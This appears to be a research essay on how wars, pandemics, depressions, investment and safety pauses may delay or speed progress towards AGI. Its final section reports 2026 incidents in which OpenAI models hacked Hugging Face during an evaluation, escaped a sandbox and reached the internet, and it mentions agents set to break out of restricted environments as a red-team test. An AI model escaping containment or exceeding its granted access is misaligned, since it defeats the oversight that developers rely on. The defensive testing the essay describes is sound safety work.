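The most detailed numbers on what urgency and state money can do for research are in *America, Jump-Started*, by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023). It covers every contract of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which the American government set up to develop weapons and medicine. Between 1940 and 1945 the office signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. Before the war, the federal government had paid for very little research outside agriculture. At the height of the war, the government was funding the work behind almost one in eight American patents.

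Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They then calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that the office had funded. Patenting in clusters with more and less funding had followed similar trends until 1940, but by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters without funding. Later government funding didn't explain the difference. Companies had moved in or started up near the wartime laboratories and kept inventing.

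The gains came slowly. Doubling a cluster's funded share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, home of the main radar laboratory, electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back afterwards, and then climbed to ten times the pre-war level by 1960. A forecaster could therefore expect a burst during the war, a dip afterwards, and a larger gain within 15 to 25 years of the war's end.

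Wartime research funding may have a smaller effect today. Gross and Sampat say it is hard to know whether their results apply to other research programmes, because the modern system is larger, better developed and global. Private companies already fund AI research heavily, whereas the wartime money went into fields where the government had spent almost nothing. Patents also measure the number of inventions better than their importance. To test whether the whole country gained, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with those filed in Britain and France, and found that patents in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50% more in the United States. But Britain and France had suffered far more damage, so some of the gap may be due to their losses.

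The war also sped up some computing projects and set back others. Gross and Sampat list electronic computing among the fields that the office advanced, but other wartime customers mattered at least as much. British codebreakers had Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking German ciphers, running by early 1944. The US Army paid for ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer for calculating the paths of artillery shells. Engineers began building it in 1943 and finished in late 1945, after the war ended. Meanwhile, John Atanasoff abandoned his electronic computer at Iowa State College in 1942 when he left for military work, and bombs destroyed Konrad Zuse's Z3 in Berlin in 1943. Britain then kept Colossus secret for about thirty years, so other engineers couldn't build on its design.

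It is hard to say how much earlier computers arrived because of military funding. Several people were already building them by 1940, but without that funding they might have waited years for a machine the size of ENIAC.

### Factories during the same war

The economic historian Alexander Field studied manufacturing instead of research and reached a much less favourable view of the war. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he defends his finding that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. Total factor productivity is how much factories produce for a given amount of labour and capital together. It had risen by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941. If that growth had continued, productivity in 1948 would have been more than a third higher.

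Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, compares those two years because both were more or less peacetime years, with real market prices. He adjusts the value of manufacturing output for inflation with consumer prices, measures labour in hours, and counts factories built by the government as well as those owned by companies. Total capital grew by 6.75% a year, but output per hour hardly grew. Productivity appears to have fallen faster during the war itself, by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. He blames sudden changes in what factories made, hoarding and shortages, and the raw materials that the United States lost to enemy action.

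The usual argument for the benefits of war is that workers learn by making weapons. Field accepts that unit costs fell as factories made more of any one model. But when a plant switched to a more advanced bomber, costs jumped and workers had to start learning again. After 1945, the country stopped making most of these products.

The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. The figures for the war years also depend on how much better the new weapons were, because munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing in 1944. Nobody can tell that from prices, because the government was the only buyer. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was also three times as useful, there was no inflation in bombers and productivity did better than Field thinks. The comparison of 1941 with 1948 mostly avoids this problem. Field also points to the First World War, after which American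 workers produced less per hour than in 1914. He cites a study of the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan defence buildups as well, in which manufacturing productivity fell in the first years.

Output can rise even when productivity falls, though. American factories built more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, and only about one in twelve of them was ready by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. A government that badly wants one product can get far more of it by accepting waste and giving up other things. If AI chips were that product, Field's result would be compatible with a war speeding up AGI. It would still be a reason not to assume that the extra chips will be cheap or that the methods used to make them will last.

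Gross and Sampat can therefore be right about research while Field is right about factories. AI depends on both better algorithms from research and more chips from factories. The wartime record supports a speed-up in algorithms more strongly than one in chips. It is not evidence of what would happen to a country that lost its main chip supplier, because the fighting hardly reached American factories.

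### Four kinds of conflict

The evidence favours a delay to AGI for roughly the first five years after an open war over Taiwan begins. Chips would run short at once, and new factories take four years or more to build. Pooling resources could offset the damage for the leading project, but probably not for long if the factories are lost. After five years the effect on timing is less clear, because the United States and others would have built new capacity with state money and might keep a large national AI project going.

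*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also predicts a delay, but adds that leaders might start to take AGI seriously during the fighting. They might then launch secret projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would speed AI up, or sabotage each other's laboratories, which would slow it down. The essay argues that the war would not necessarily give China the lead, because Chinese developers also depend on Taiwan's chips, and the United States would still have the Arizona factory and Intel.

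If a great-power war stays away from Taiwan, the United States of 1941 to 1945 becomes a better precedent. Wartime contracts could begin to help AI research within a year or two. The war would also slow AI by competing for ships, energy and people, and by damaging sole suppliers outside Asia. For example, a war in Europe could interrupt deliveries from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. Research could gain or lose people, depending on what the military wants from them. Gross and Sampat note that the First World War drew scientists out of their laboratories, whereas the contracts of the 1940s paid many to work in them.

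The evidence doesn't clearly favour either direction for the first five years of such a war. Over ten years or more, it leans towards a speed-up if the government treats AI as it treated radar in the Second World War. But money for military AI might go to narrow products. Ukraine's and Russia's demand for drones, for instance, encourages work on AI that can recognize a target, which may do little to advance AI that can do nearly all intellectual work.

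**A cold war with export controls.** A long rivalry without fighting is better for AI progress than a war. During the Cold War, the government's share of patents peaked at roughly half its wartime level, but the funding lasted for decades.

Export controls slow the country they target. American rules stop TSMC from making its most advanced chips for China's largest technology companies, which leaves them with SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026), a trade news article, places SMIC one or two generations behind TSMC. Because TSMC sells every wafer it makes, the chips that Chinese companies can't buy go to other customers, usually American ones. The controls may therefore bring the first AGI slightly forward if an American company builds it, even though they delay China's. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare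 argues that Beijing could also try to slow American AI if it believes the United States is near a breakthrough, and that China has already begun to strike at American supply chains.

The best evidence for a speed-up comes from the months before the United States entered the Second World War. President Roosevelt set up the first wartime research committee in June 1940, eighteen months before Pearl Harbor, because scientists and officials expected to need new weapons. The disruption that Field describes had barely started by December 1941. Only about 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had happened by then, and civilian production was almost undisturbed. A threat that never becomes a war can therefore bring much of the research without the shortages.

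TSMC's Arizona factories are partly a response to the threat of a war over Taiwan. They add capacity and would reduce the loss of chip supply if war came. Their effect on AGI takes five to ten years to appear, and it is probably small because they partly replace factories that TSMC might have built in Taiwan. Pressure short of war could also help China. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might loosen its export controls, or give China access to TSMC's technology, to settle a blockade peacefully.

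| Conflict | First five years | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Open war over Taiwan | Delay, perhaps long | Unclear |
| Great-power war elsewhere | Unclear | Probably a speed-up |
| Cold war with export controls | Small speed-up for the leader, delay for the rival | Small speed-up |
| Threat without war | Little effect | Small speed-up |

### State spending so far

Rivalry with China has already led the American government to spend more on chips. Gross and Sampat describe the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as the largest public investment in applied research since the Cold War. The act includes $20 billion for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation and $10 billion for regional technology centres. It also gave TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and access to up to $5 billion in loans for its first three Arizona factories. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's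 Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that President Trump argues making chips at home is critical to national security and to keeping America's lead in AI.

This money is for chips and technology in general, not for a state programme to build AGI. It is also small compared with what companies spend. The grants are about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC planned to spend before March 2025, and 2.5% of the $265 billion it plans to spend now. TSMC cites strong demand from American customers as a reason for expanding. Most of the factories might therefore have been built without a rivalry, though perhaps in Taiwan.

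Recent trends in computing power already include spending driven by rivalry with China, so a forecaster who adds that rivalry as an accelerating event should count only support beyond the present level, such as a government starting to buy chips for a national AI project.

### Forecasts that separate the two directions

Forecasters rarely ask whether a war would delay AGI or speed it up. One exception is the play-money prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, whose creator wants to compare the damage to the chip supply with the boost from military research. In December 2025, the market's probability that a war would shorten timelines was 18%. One trader thought such a war would be too short for military research to outweigh the loss of chips.

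The market is small, and the way it will be settled makes it weak evidence about the effect of a war. If a war happens, the creator plans to settle the market using the Metaculus question on the date of AGI, so traders are betting on how Metaculus forecasters will react. If China attacked because American AI seemed close to a breakthrough, forecasters might move their dates earlier in response to the breakthrough, and the market would settle as if the war had caused the change.

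The 18% is still useful as a rough split. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes another play-money market, on Manifold, that gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though its author thinks the 22% a bit high. Applying the split to the later figure gives

0.37 × 0.82 ≈ 30% for an invasion that delays AGI

0.37 × 0.18 ≈ 7% for an invasion that brings it forward

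These figures are much higher than the "low" likelihood that Bloomberg Economics gives to a war, and they don't include how much an invasion would change the timeline. If the invasions that delay AGI do so by three years on average and the others speed it up by one year, the expected delay is about ten months. If the surviving factories expand quickly and the average delay is only one year, the expected delay is less than three months.

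A single split for all dates also leaves out the effect of timing. The commenter on Taiwan thought a late invasion was much less likely than an early one to speed up AI, but a late invasion would also do less damage if factories in Arizona are making 2-nanometre chips on schedule by then.

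## Whether pandemics and depressions only delay

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat pandemics and depressions, like war, as events that can only delay AGI. They give a 90% chance that no pandemic derails it by 2043 and a 95% chance that no depression does. Unlike a war over Taiwan, both kinds of event have precedents. AI developers recently worked through a pandemic, and economists have studied in detail how the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis affected research.

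### The chip shortage

Covid-19 affected computing most directly through the chip shortage that began in 2020, though the pandemic was only one of the causes. According to the US Commerce Department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, manufacturers were struggling before 2020 to get equipment for making older kinds of chips, and electric cars and 5G networks were raising demand. During the pandemic, people bought more of almost everything that contains chips, while fires, winter storms, power shortages and Covid-19 outbreaks closed factories.

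More than 150 companies answered the Commerce Department's questions. The median buyer wanted 17% more chips in 2021 than in 2019, but factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020 and could make few more. Buyers' stocks of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than five, so a closure of two or three weeks at a factory overseas could stop an American assembly line. The department put the loss to carmakers at nearly 8 million vehicles in 2021.

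AI developers suffered much less, because the shortage was worst in older types of chip. The scarcest logic chips were made with 40-nanometre or older technology, whereas TSMC made Nvidia's main AI chip of 2020, the A100, with 7-nanometre technology. The shortage still affected AI chips somewhat, since buyers also reported too little packaging capacity.

The pandemic also raised demand for computing. Lockdowns moved work, school and shopping online, and cloud companies bought more equipment in response. Nvidia's revenue from data centres rose from about $3 billion in the year to January 2020 to more than $10 billion two years later, although some of the increase came from its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. That growth makes it unlikely that a shortage seriously held back AI.

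Chip companies responded by spending close to $150 billion on factories in 2021. They had never spent more than $115 billion in a year before. The Commerce Department also used the shortage to argue for a proposed $52 billion in support for American chipmaking, and Congress passed a similar sum in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. So Covid-19 helped prompt a mobilization that will slowly benefit AI, though rivalry with China was also a motive.

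### AI training from 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, during the first wave of lockdowns. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, took about eight times as many. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and hasn't said how much computation it used, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 60 times the figure for GPT-3. GPT-3 cost an estimated few million dollars to train, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

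These figures show rapid growth and no slowdown, and neither of the two sudden changes that Scott Alexander found in the history of AI falls in these years. The pandemic is a poor explanation for the growth. GPT-3 had shown developers that larger models worked better, which gave them a reason to spend more regardless of the pandemic. Low interest rates may have helped, as the Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in March 2020 and kept it there for two years.

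A small effect could easily go undetected. If training computation grows fourfold a year, a three-month delay makes each run about 30% smaller than it would have been. Developers complete only a few of the largest runs each year, and those differ from one another by much more than that. The record therefore makes a delay of a year or more unlikely, but it is consistent with a delay of a few months, no delay, or a gain of a few months. It also covers only one pandemic, during which most AI researchers could work from home.

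### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defence and health departments to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year. They saved time mainly by having companies do things in parallel that vaccine makers usually do one after another:

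- Companies combined phases of their clinical trials or ran them at the same time.
- They began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished, and in some cases the government took on the risk that a vaccine would fail.
- The programme backed six candidates built on different technologies, so that one failure wouldn't end it.
- Officials gave 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, which obliged suppliers to serve vaccine makers first.

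Americans received the first doses on 14 December 2020, seven months after the announcement and less than a year after research began. Vaccines had usually taken about ten years to develop, and the previous fastest, for mumps, took about four. The programme wasn't responsible for all the time saved. Companies had begun clinical trials by the end of March, before it existed, and Pfizer and BioNTech developed the first authorized vaccine without its research money, although the government ordered doses in advance.

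The pandemic also slowed the vaccine programme it had prompted. Staff at one vaccine factory told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 300 million doses the government had aimed for.

Warp Speed therefore shows that a pandemic can speed up a technology. But it is weak evidence that one would speed up AGI, because a pandemic makes vaccines much more urgent than AI. In March 2020, for example, the White House, IBM and the US Department of Energy set up a consortium that gave Covid-19 researchers time on some of the country's largest supercomputers. A future government might also pay for AI that designs drugs, but such a system could be very good at biology and of little use for most other work.

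The programme's methods would also speed up AI less than they did vaccines. Most vaccine candidates fail, so companies normally wait for trial results before they build factories, and a government that covers their losses can save them years. AI companies already order chips and build data centres before they know how good the next model will be. Vaccine makers could also reuse designs and safety data from earlier vaccines, but nobody has a nearly finished design for AGI. The $13 billion is about 5% of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona alone.

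Warp Speed didn't last, either. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the partnership was renamed and then dissolved, and that the health department took over its work. The gains from the wartime research contracts of the 1940s took decades to build up, so a programme that closes within two years is less likely to produce similar gains.

### A deadlier pandemic

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 1% of humanity, roughly ten times the share that Covid-19 had killed by 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite research that puts the risk of another like it at about 1% a year. Programmers might again work from home, but chip factory technicians and data centre builders can't. Chip factories stayed above 90% of capacity during Covid-19 because enough people came to work. If many workers refused to come in, or died, output would fall sharply.

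The length of a closure matters less than what happens afterwards. Suppose the world's AI computing power normally doubles in a year, from 100 units to 200, and every chip factory closes for six months. Factories then add 50 units instead of 100, for a total of 150. The world would normally have reached 150 after seven months, so the delay is five months. The delay shrinks in later years if production returns to its old path. It would be much longer if a pandemic killed many of the engineers TSMC's advantage depends on, or if companies stopped building new factories for several years.

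A deadly pandemic might also speed up AI by making workers scarce, which would give employers a stronger reason to automate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer a small precedent when they point out that the case for remote work was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, and that companies reconsidered it only because of a pandemic. Faster adoption would bring the AGI date forward in forecasts like theirs, but less so in surveys that ask only what is feasible.

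A pandemic much worse than Covid-19 seems likely to delay AGI more than it speeds it up, because companies that wanted to automate would first need working factories.

### Research in the Great Depression

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' main evidence that depressions delay technology is that American patent applications fell by more than 40% during the Great Depression and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. But Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argues that no comparable period in American history saw faster technological progress than 1929 to 1941.

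Field's result depends on his choice of years. The economist John Kendrick found that total factor productivity grew 2% a year from 1919 to 1929 and 1.6% a year from 1929 to 1937. Field objects that 14.3% of workers were still unemployed in 1937, compared with 3.2% in 1929, and that measured productivity is usually low when an economy has only half recovered. He instead measures from 1929 to 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9% but war production had barely started, and gets 2.27% a year.

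Companies also hired more researchers during the slump. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, counts 6,274 company researchers in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, he says companies founded about 73 research laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, compared with 66 a year in the previous decade.

Patents could fall while research grew because independent inventors produced about 70% of American patents in the 1920s. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compared counties where many banks had suspended business with counties where few had. Independent inventors' patents fell by 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap lasted for 70 years. Large companies there patented more, partly because they employed the kind of young inventors who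 could no longer work alone. Most of the lost patents were of lower quality, and an earlier version of the paper, *Crisis Innovation*, found no observable change in how often later patents cited work from these places.

The 40% fall in applications therefore overstates the damage to technology. But Field's evidence doesn't show that the Depression caused the progress. He credits the progress mostly to the spread of electric motors through factories, which had begun earlier, to company research, and to public works such as roads and dams. Progress might have been faster without the slump. In *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, Field (2006) found that productivity in manufacturing, the closest match to chipmaking, grew only half as fast as in the 1920s.

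Babina and colleagues also found that the drop in patenting was related to the disruption to finance, not to the fall in shop sales or the rise in unemployment. Forecasters should therefore care less about how far GDP falls than about whether AI's funders can keep funding it.

### The downturns of 2001 and 2008

Research spending fell only slightly in the two downturns that have hit computing companies since. American companies cut it by about 4% in 2002, after the dot-com crash, and by about 3% in 2009. Chip sales fell more, dropping by about a third in 2001 and by about 9% in 2009. They took until 2004 to recover from the first drop but less than a year to recover from the second.

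Mezzanotti and Simcoe, in *Financial Frictions and Innovation Investment*, found that American companies that needed more refinancing during the 2008 crisis cut research and development more. Almost all of the reduction came from basic and applied research, which take longest to produce results, while product development hardly changed. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would keep improving current products and drop riskier work on new methods. That would barely slow progress at first, but the delay would appear years later if AGI needs one of those methods.

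The commenter who discussed Taiwan with Sanders doubted that financial crises affect AI, and saw no sign that past ones had derailed trends in model size, training computation, dataset size or the strength of chess programs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that half of all depressions would push transformative AGI past 2043, while the commenter suggested that one financial crisis in ten would. Given their 10% chance of a depression, the commenter's figure lowers the chance of derailment from 5% to 1%.

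The commenter is probably right about the past, but the past is a poor guide because AI used to be cheap. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards. A banking crisis was unlikely to stop a project that a university could easily afford. The commenter conceded that a fall in capital spending might matter once the best models became extremely expensive, though investors might cut AI last if it seemed close to AGI.

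### How AI companies pay for chips now

The best models are now extremely expensive. The largest technology companies can pay for much of their computing with profits from older businesses such as advertising, but Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' spending depends mostly on investors' expectations. Borrowing has also grown. In October 2025, for example, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and set up a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build a data centre in Louisiana. Babina and colleagues cite research finding that the Depression did little harm to companies that ran their own laboratories in the 1930s, except in industries that relied heavily on outside finance. Much of the AI industry now relies heavily on it too.

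A crash wouldn't destroy the chips that developers already have. Suppose again that computing power normally doubles each year, from 100 units to 200 and then 400, and that a crash halves purchases for two years. Developers then have 250 units instead of 400, which puts them eight months behind. If purchases return to their old path, the delay shrinks to less than four months a year later. If purchases keep doubling each year but stay at half the old path, the delay approaches one year. The second case becomes more likely if chipmakers cancel new factories during the slump, because fewer chips will be available when buyers return.

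The leading developer might lose less than the industry as a whole. If investors abandoned the start-ups, richer companies could hire their researchers and buy their data centres cheaply, much as large companies hired inventors in the 1930s.

The crash might also start with AI. If investors sell because models have stopped improving, the crash is mostly a result of the AI slowdown, so a forecaster who has already allowed for slower technical progress shouldn't lower the estimate again for the crash. The commenter also argued that AI that already automates a fifth of all work should make a severe depression much less likely than in the past. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 10% on about two centuries of history. But a boom built on borrowed money can end in a crash, so rapid progress doesn't clearly make depressions rarer.

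### Entries for a forecaster's list

The sizes below are rough judgements from the evidence above.

| Event | Direction | Size | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic like Covid-19 | Slight delay, then perhaps a slight speed-up | Less than six months either way | Delay within two years, speed-up after about five |
| Pandemic like 1918, or worse | Delay | Months if factories reopen with their staff, several years if not | At once |
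| Recession like 2001 or 2008 | Delay | Four months to a year | Within three years for chips, later for new methods |
| Depression that cuts off finance for AI | Delay | About two years, more if chipmakers stop building | Within five years |

The two years in the last row match the earlier example from Cotra's model, in which budgets stay flat for five years. A forecast that runs to 2060 could still include a small speed-up from a depression, because laboratories that expand during a slump may produce results for decades.

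Pandemics and depressions have little effect on a forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance by 2043, rising by two points a year. The chance of a pandemic like that of 1918, at 1% a year, is about 16% by then. Even if one always delayed AGI by five years, the risk would lower the forecast by only 1.6 points. The risk of a depression, at 0.5% a year and with a two-year delay, would lower it by another 0.3 points. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give depressions a 5% chance of derailing AGI and natural pandemics another 5%, which is half of their 10% for pandemics of every kind. Together these would lower the same forecast by about five points. Their higher figures fit their view that if AGI arrives by 2043, it will be only just in time.

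## What has sped up or slowed AI since 2022

The 2022 tournament stopped accepting forecasts on 31 October 2022. Since then there has been no depression, no new pandemic and no war over Taiwan. AI has been most visibly affected by an investment boom and, in 2026, by pauses at two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their lists, forecasters had named slowdowns more clearly than the boom.

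### The cost of the largest training run

Forecasters in the tournament predicted how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median superforecaster answered $35 million and the median expert $60 million, according to Hadshar. The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and came down after discussion.

The teams gave several reasons for low figures:

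- Costs had stopped rising. Team 337 thought the largest models had cost around $10 million to train for several years. Team 341 calculated that a run in 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on the earlier trend, and GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.
- The earlier trend couldn't last. Team 341 pointed out that it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budgets of even the biggest companies.
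- Developers were running short of text to train on. Team 336 expected this to keep models small, and thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022.
- Cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the cost of larger models.
- Companies might lose interest. Team 340 wondered whether the recent spending was "just researchers showing off", and team 336 saw Meta and Google cutting costs.

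Of the reasons for the low forecasts, only the cost-cutting at Meta and Google resembles an outside event. The others concern the technology and its economics, so the forecasts weren't low because of a long list of possible disasters.

OpenAI had probably passed the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 before the tournament closed, because it had already trained GPT-4 at about three times that cost. Participants couldn't have known this, and Altman's figure of more than $100 million may cover more than the computation for one run. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost only $60 million. But at Epoch AI's growth rates of 34% to 91% a year, the largest run of 2024 would cost $80 million to $115 million, still two to three times the superforecasters' median.

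Companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so for later years the best evidence is their total spending. Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use.

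Anthropic's $5.93 billion covers many training runs and experiments, but a run that used just 1% of it would cost $59 million. The superforecasters' fastest growth rate, 11% a year, would raise their $35 million figure to only $43 million in 2026.

Anthropic plans to spend far more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that total from the same filing, while Tom's Hardware adds up the company's chip contracts to roughly $800 billion, presumably by counting different deals. The five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year, so the company can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep providing money. Both have happened so far, with revenue in the first half of 2026 at 14 times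 its level a year earlier and the share sale in November raising $81.3 billion.

### The tournament's AI forecasts against outcomes

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the answers concerned how well AI would do on particular tests. This is the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

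| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems in mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four tests, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results aren't independent evidence about the forecasters' judgement, because language models improved at mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time and for related reasons. A forecaster who underestimated these models in general would have been wrong on all four.

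The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 0.01 million. A general habit of thinking of obstacles first would have led participants to underestimate progress there too.

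Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend, nor did the median of all their forecasts. The institute attributes this to many questions being about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. So over two or three years, someone who ignored every outside event that might speed up or slow AI would have done at least as well as people who thought about them carefully.

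The questions that bear on AGI will be settled later. In 2030 the institute will check whether Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### ChatGPT and the investment boom

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and investment in AI rose sharply. One can describe this as an event that sped up AI or as the continuation of a trend.

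Cotra's 2020 projection of AI spending supports the case for a trend. It did not depend on an event like the release of ChatGPT, and Alexander judges it close to what happened. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so it had already decided to spend at least ten times what GPT-3 cost. Alexander identifies two sudden changes in the history of AI, and neither came in the months after the release.

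On the other reading, ChatGPT's release was one company's decision, and it changed how investors saw the technology. Interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting costs at the time, which should have slowed spending. The release is also the obvious candidate for the early "wake up" that Davidson warned about.

The two readings differ mainly over how long the boom would have waited without ChatGPT. Suppose the release made training budgets grow by 91% a year instead of 34%, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. In the worked example on Cotra's model, where effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, each year of the faster growth brings AGI forward by

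log(1.91 ÷ 1.34) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 0.4 years

or about five months. If another company would have set off the same boom a year later, those five months are the whole effect. If nobody would have done so for five years, the effect is about two years. The shorter wait seems more likely, because Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that it hadn't released widely. On that view ChatGPT was an accelerating event, but a small one on top of a fast trend.

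Whether the boom counts as a speedup also depends on which trend a forecaster had in mind. It was a break from the trend for team 337, which thought costs had been flat for years, but it was roughly what Cotra had assumed.

None of the six "external factors" in the tournament's timelines summary is a commercial boom. The companion summary on spending includes two related reasons for higher spending. Team 336 mentioned strong competition between companies "with deep pockets", and team 343 expected more money to follow as AI created value. Still, team 343's median spending forecast for 2024 was only $25 million, so its members didn't expect a boom soon. The commenter who proposed rerailments in reply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also named very fast growth in investment, but did so in 2023, after the boom had begun.

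Expert surveys are the best measure of how published dates have changed. In the AI Impacts series, the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year before the 2023 survey, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Investment alone can't explain this shift, because respondents had also learned that language models were more capable than they had thought. No one can know before AGI arrives how much sooner the boom will bring it.

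### Faster research at Anthropic

The built-in speed-up, AI helping with its own development, has also begun. A team from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring its size. On well-defined tasks, the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index of test results gives 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain.

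The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

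METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This means the investment boom and the faster research are at least partly separate, so a forecaster who has raised her estimate for one hasn't necessarily accounted for the other. They aren't fully independent, though, because investment also pays for the computers on which AI does research.

The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines and that the speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that events were running slower than in *AI 2027*. The two claims are compatible because Zvi compares only the effect of AI on research, while the group compared the whole story.

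### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training, and did so again in September after another model escaped. Anthropic postponed a training run in the autumn, though no incident had prompted it, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| Company | What stopped | Reason | Length |
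|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models close to release | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
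| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage | More time for security and for aligning the model with human values | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some new models | Waiting for better filters against misuse | No end date |

Heath (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and OpenAI gave its length in a September post, *Path to Astra*. The 11-day figure comes from OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

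Both of OpenAI's pauses have ended. Before restarting training on 1 October, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's delay was still in effect in early December. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

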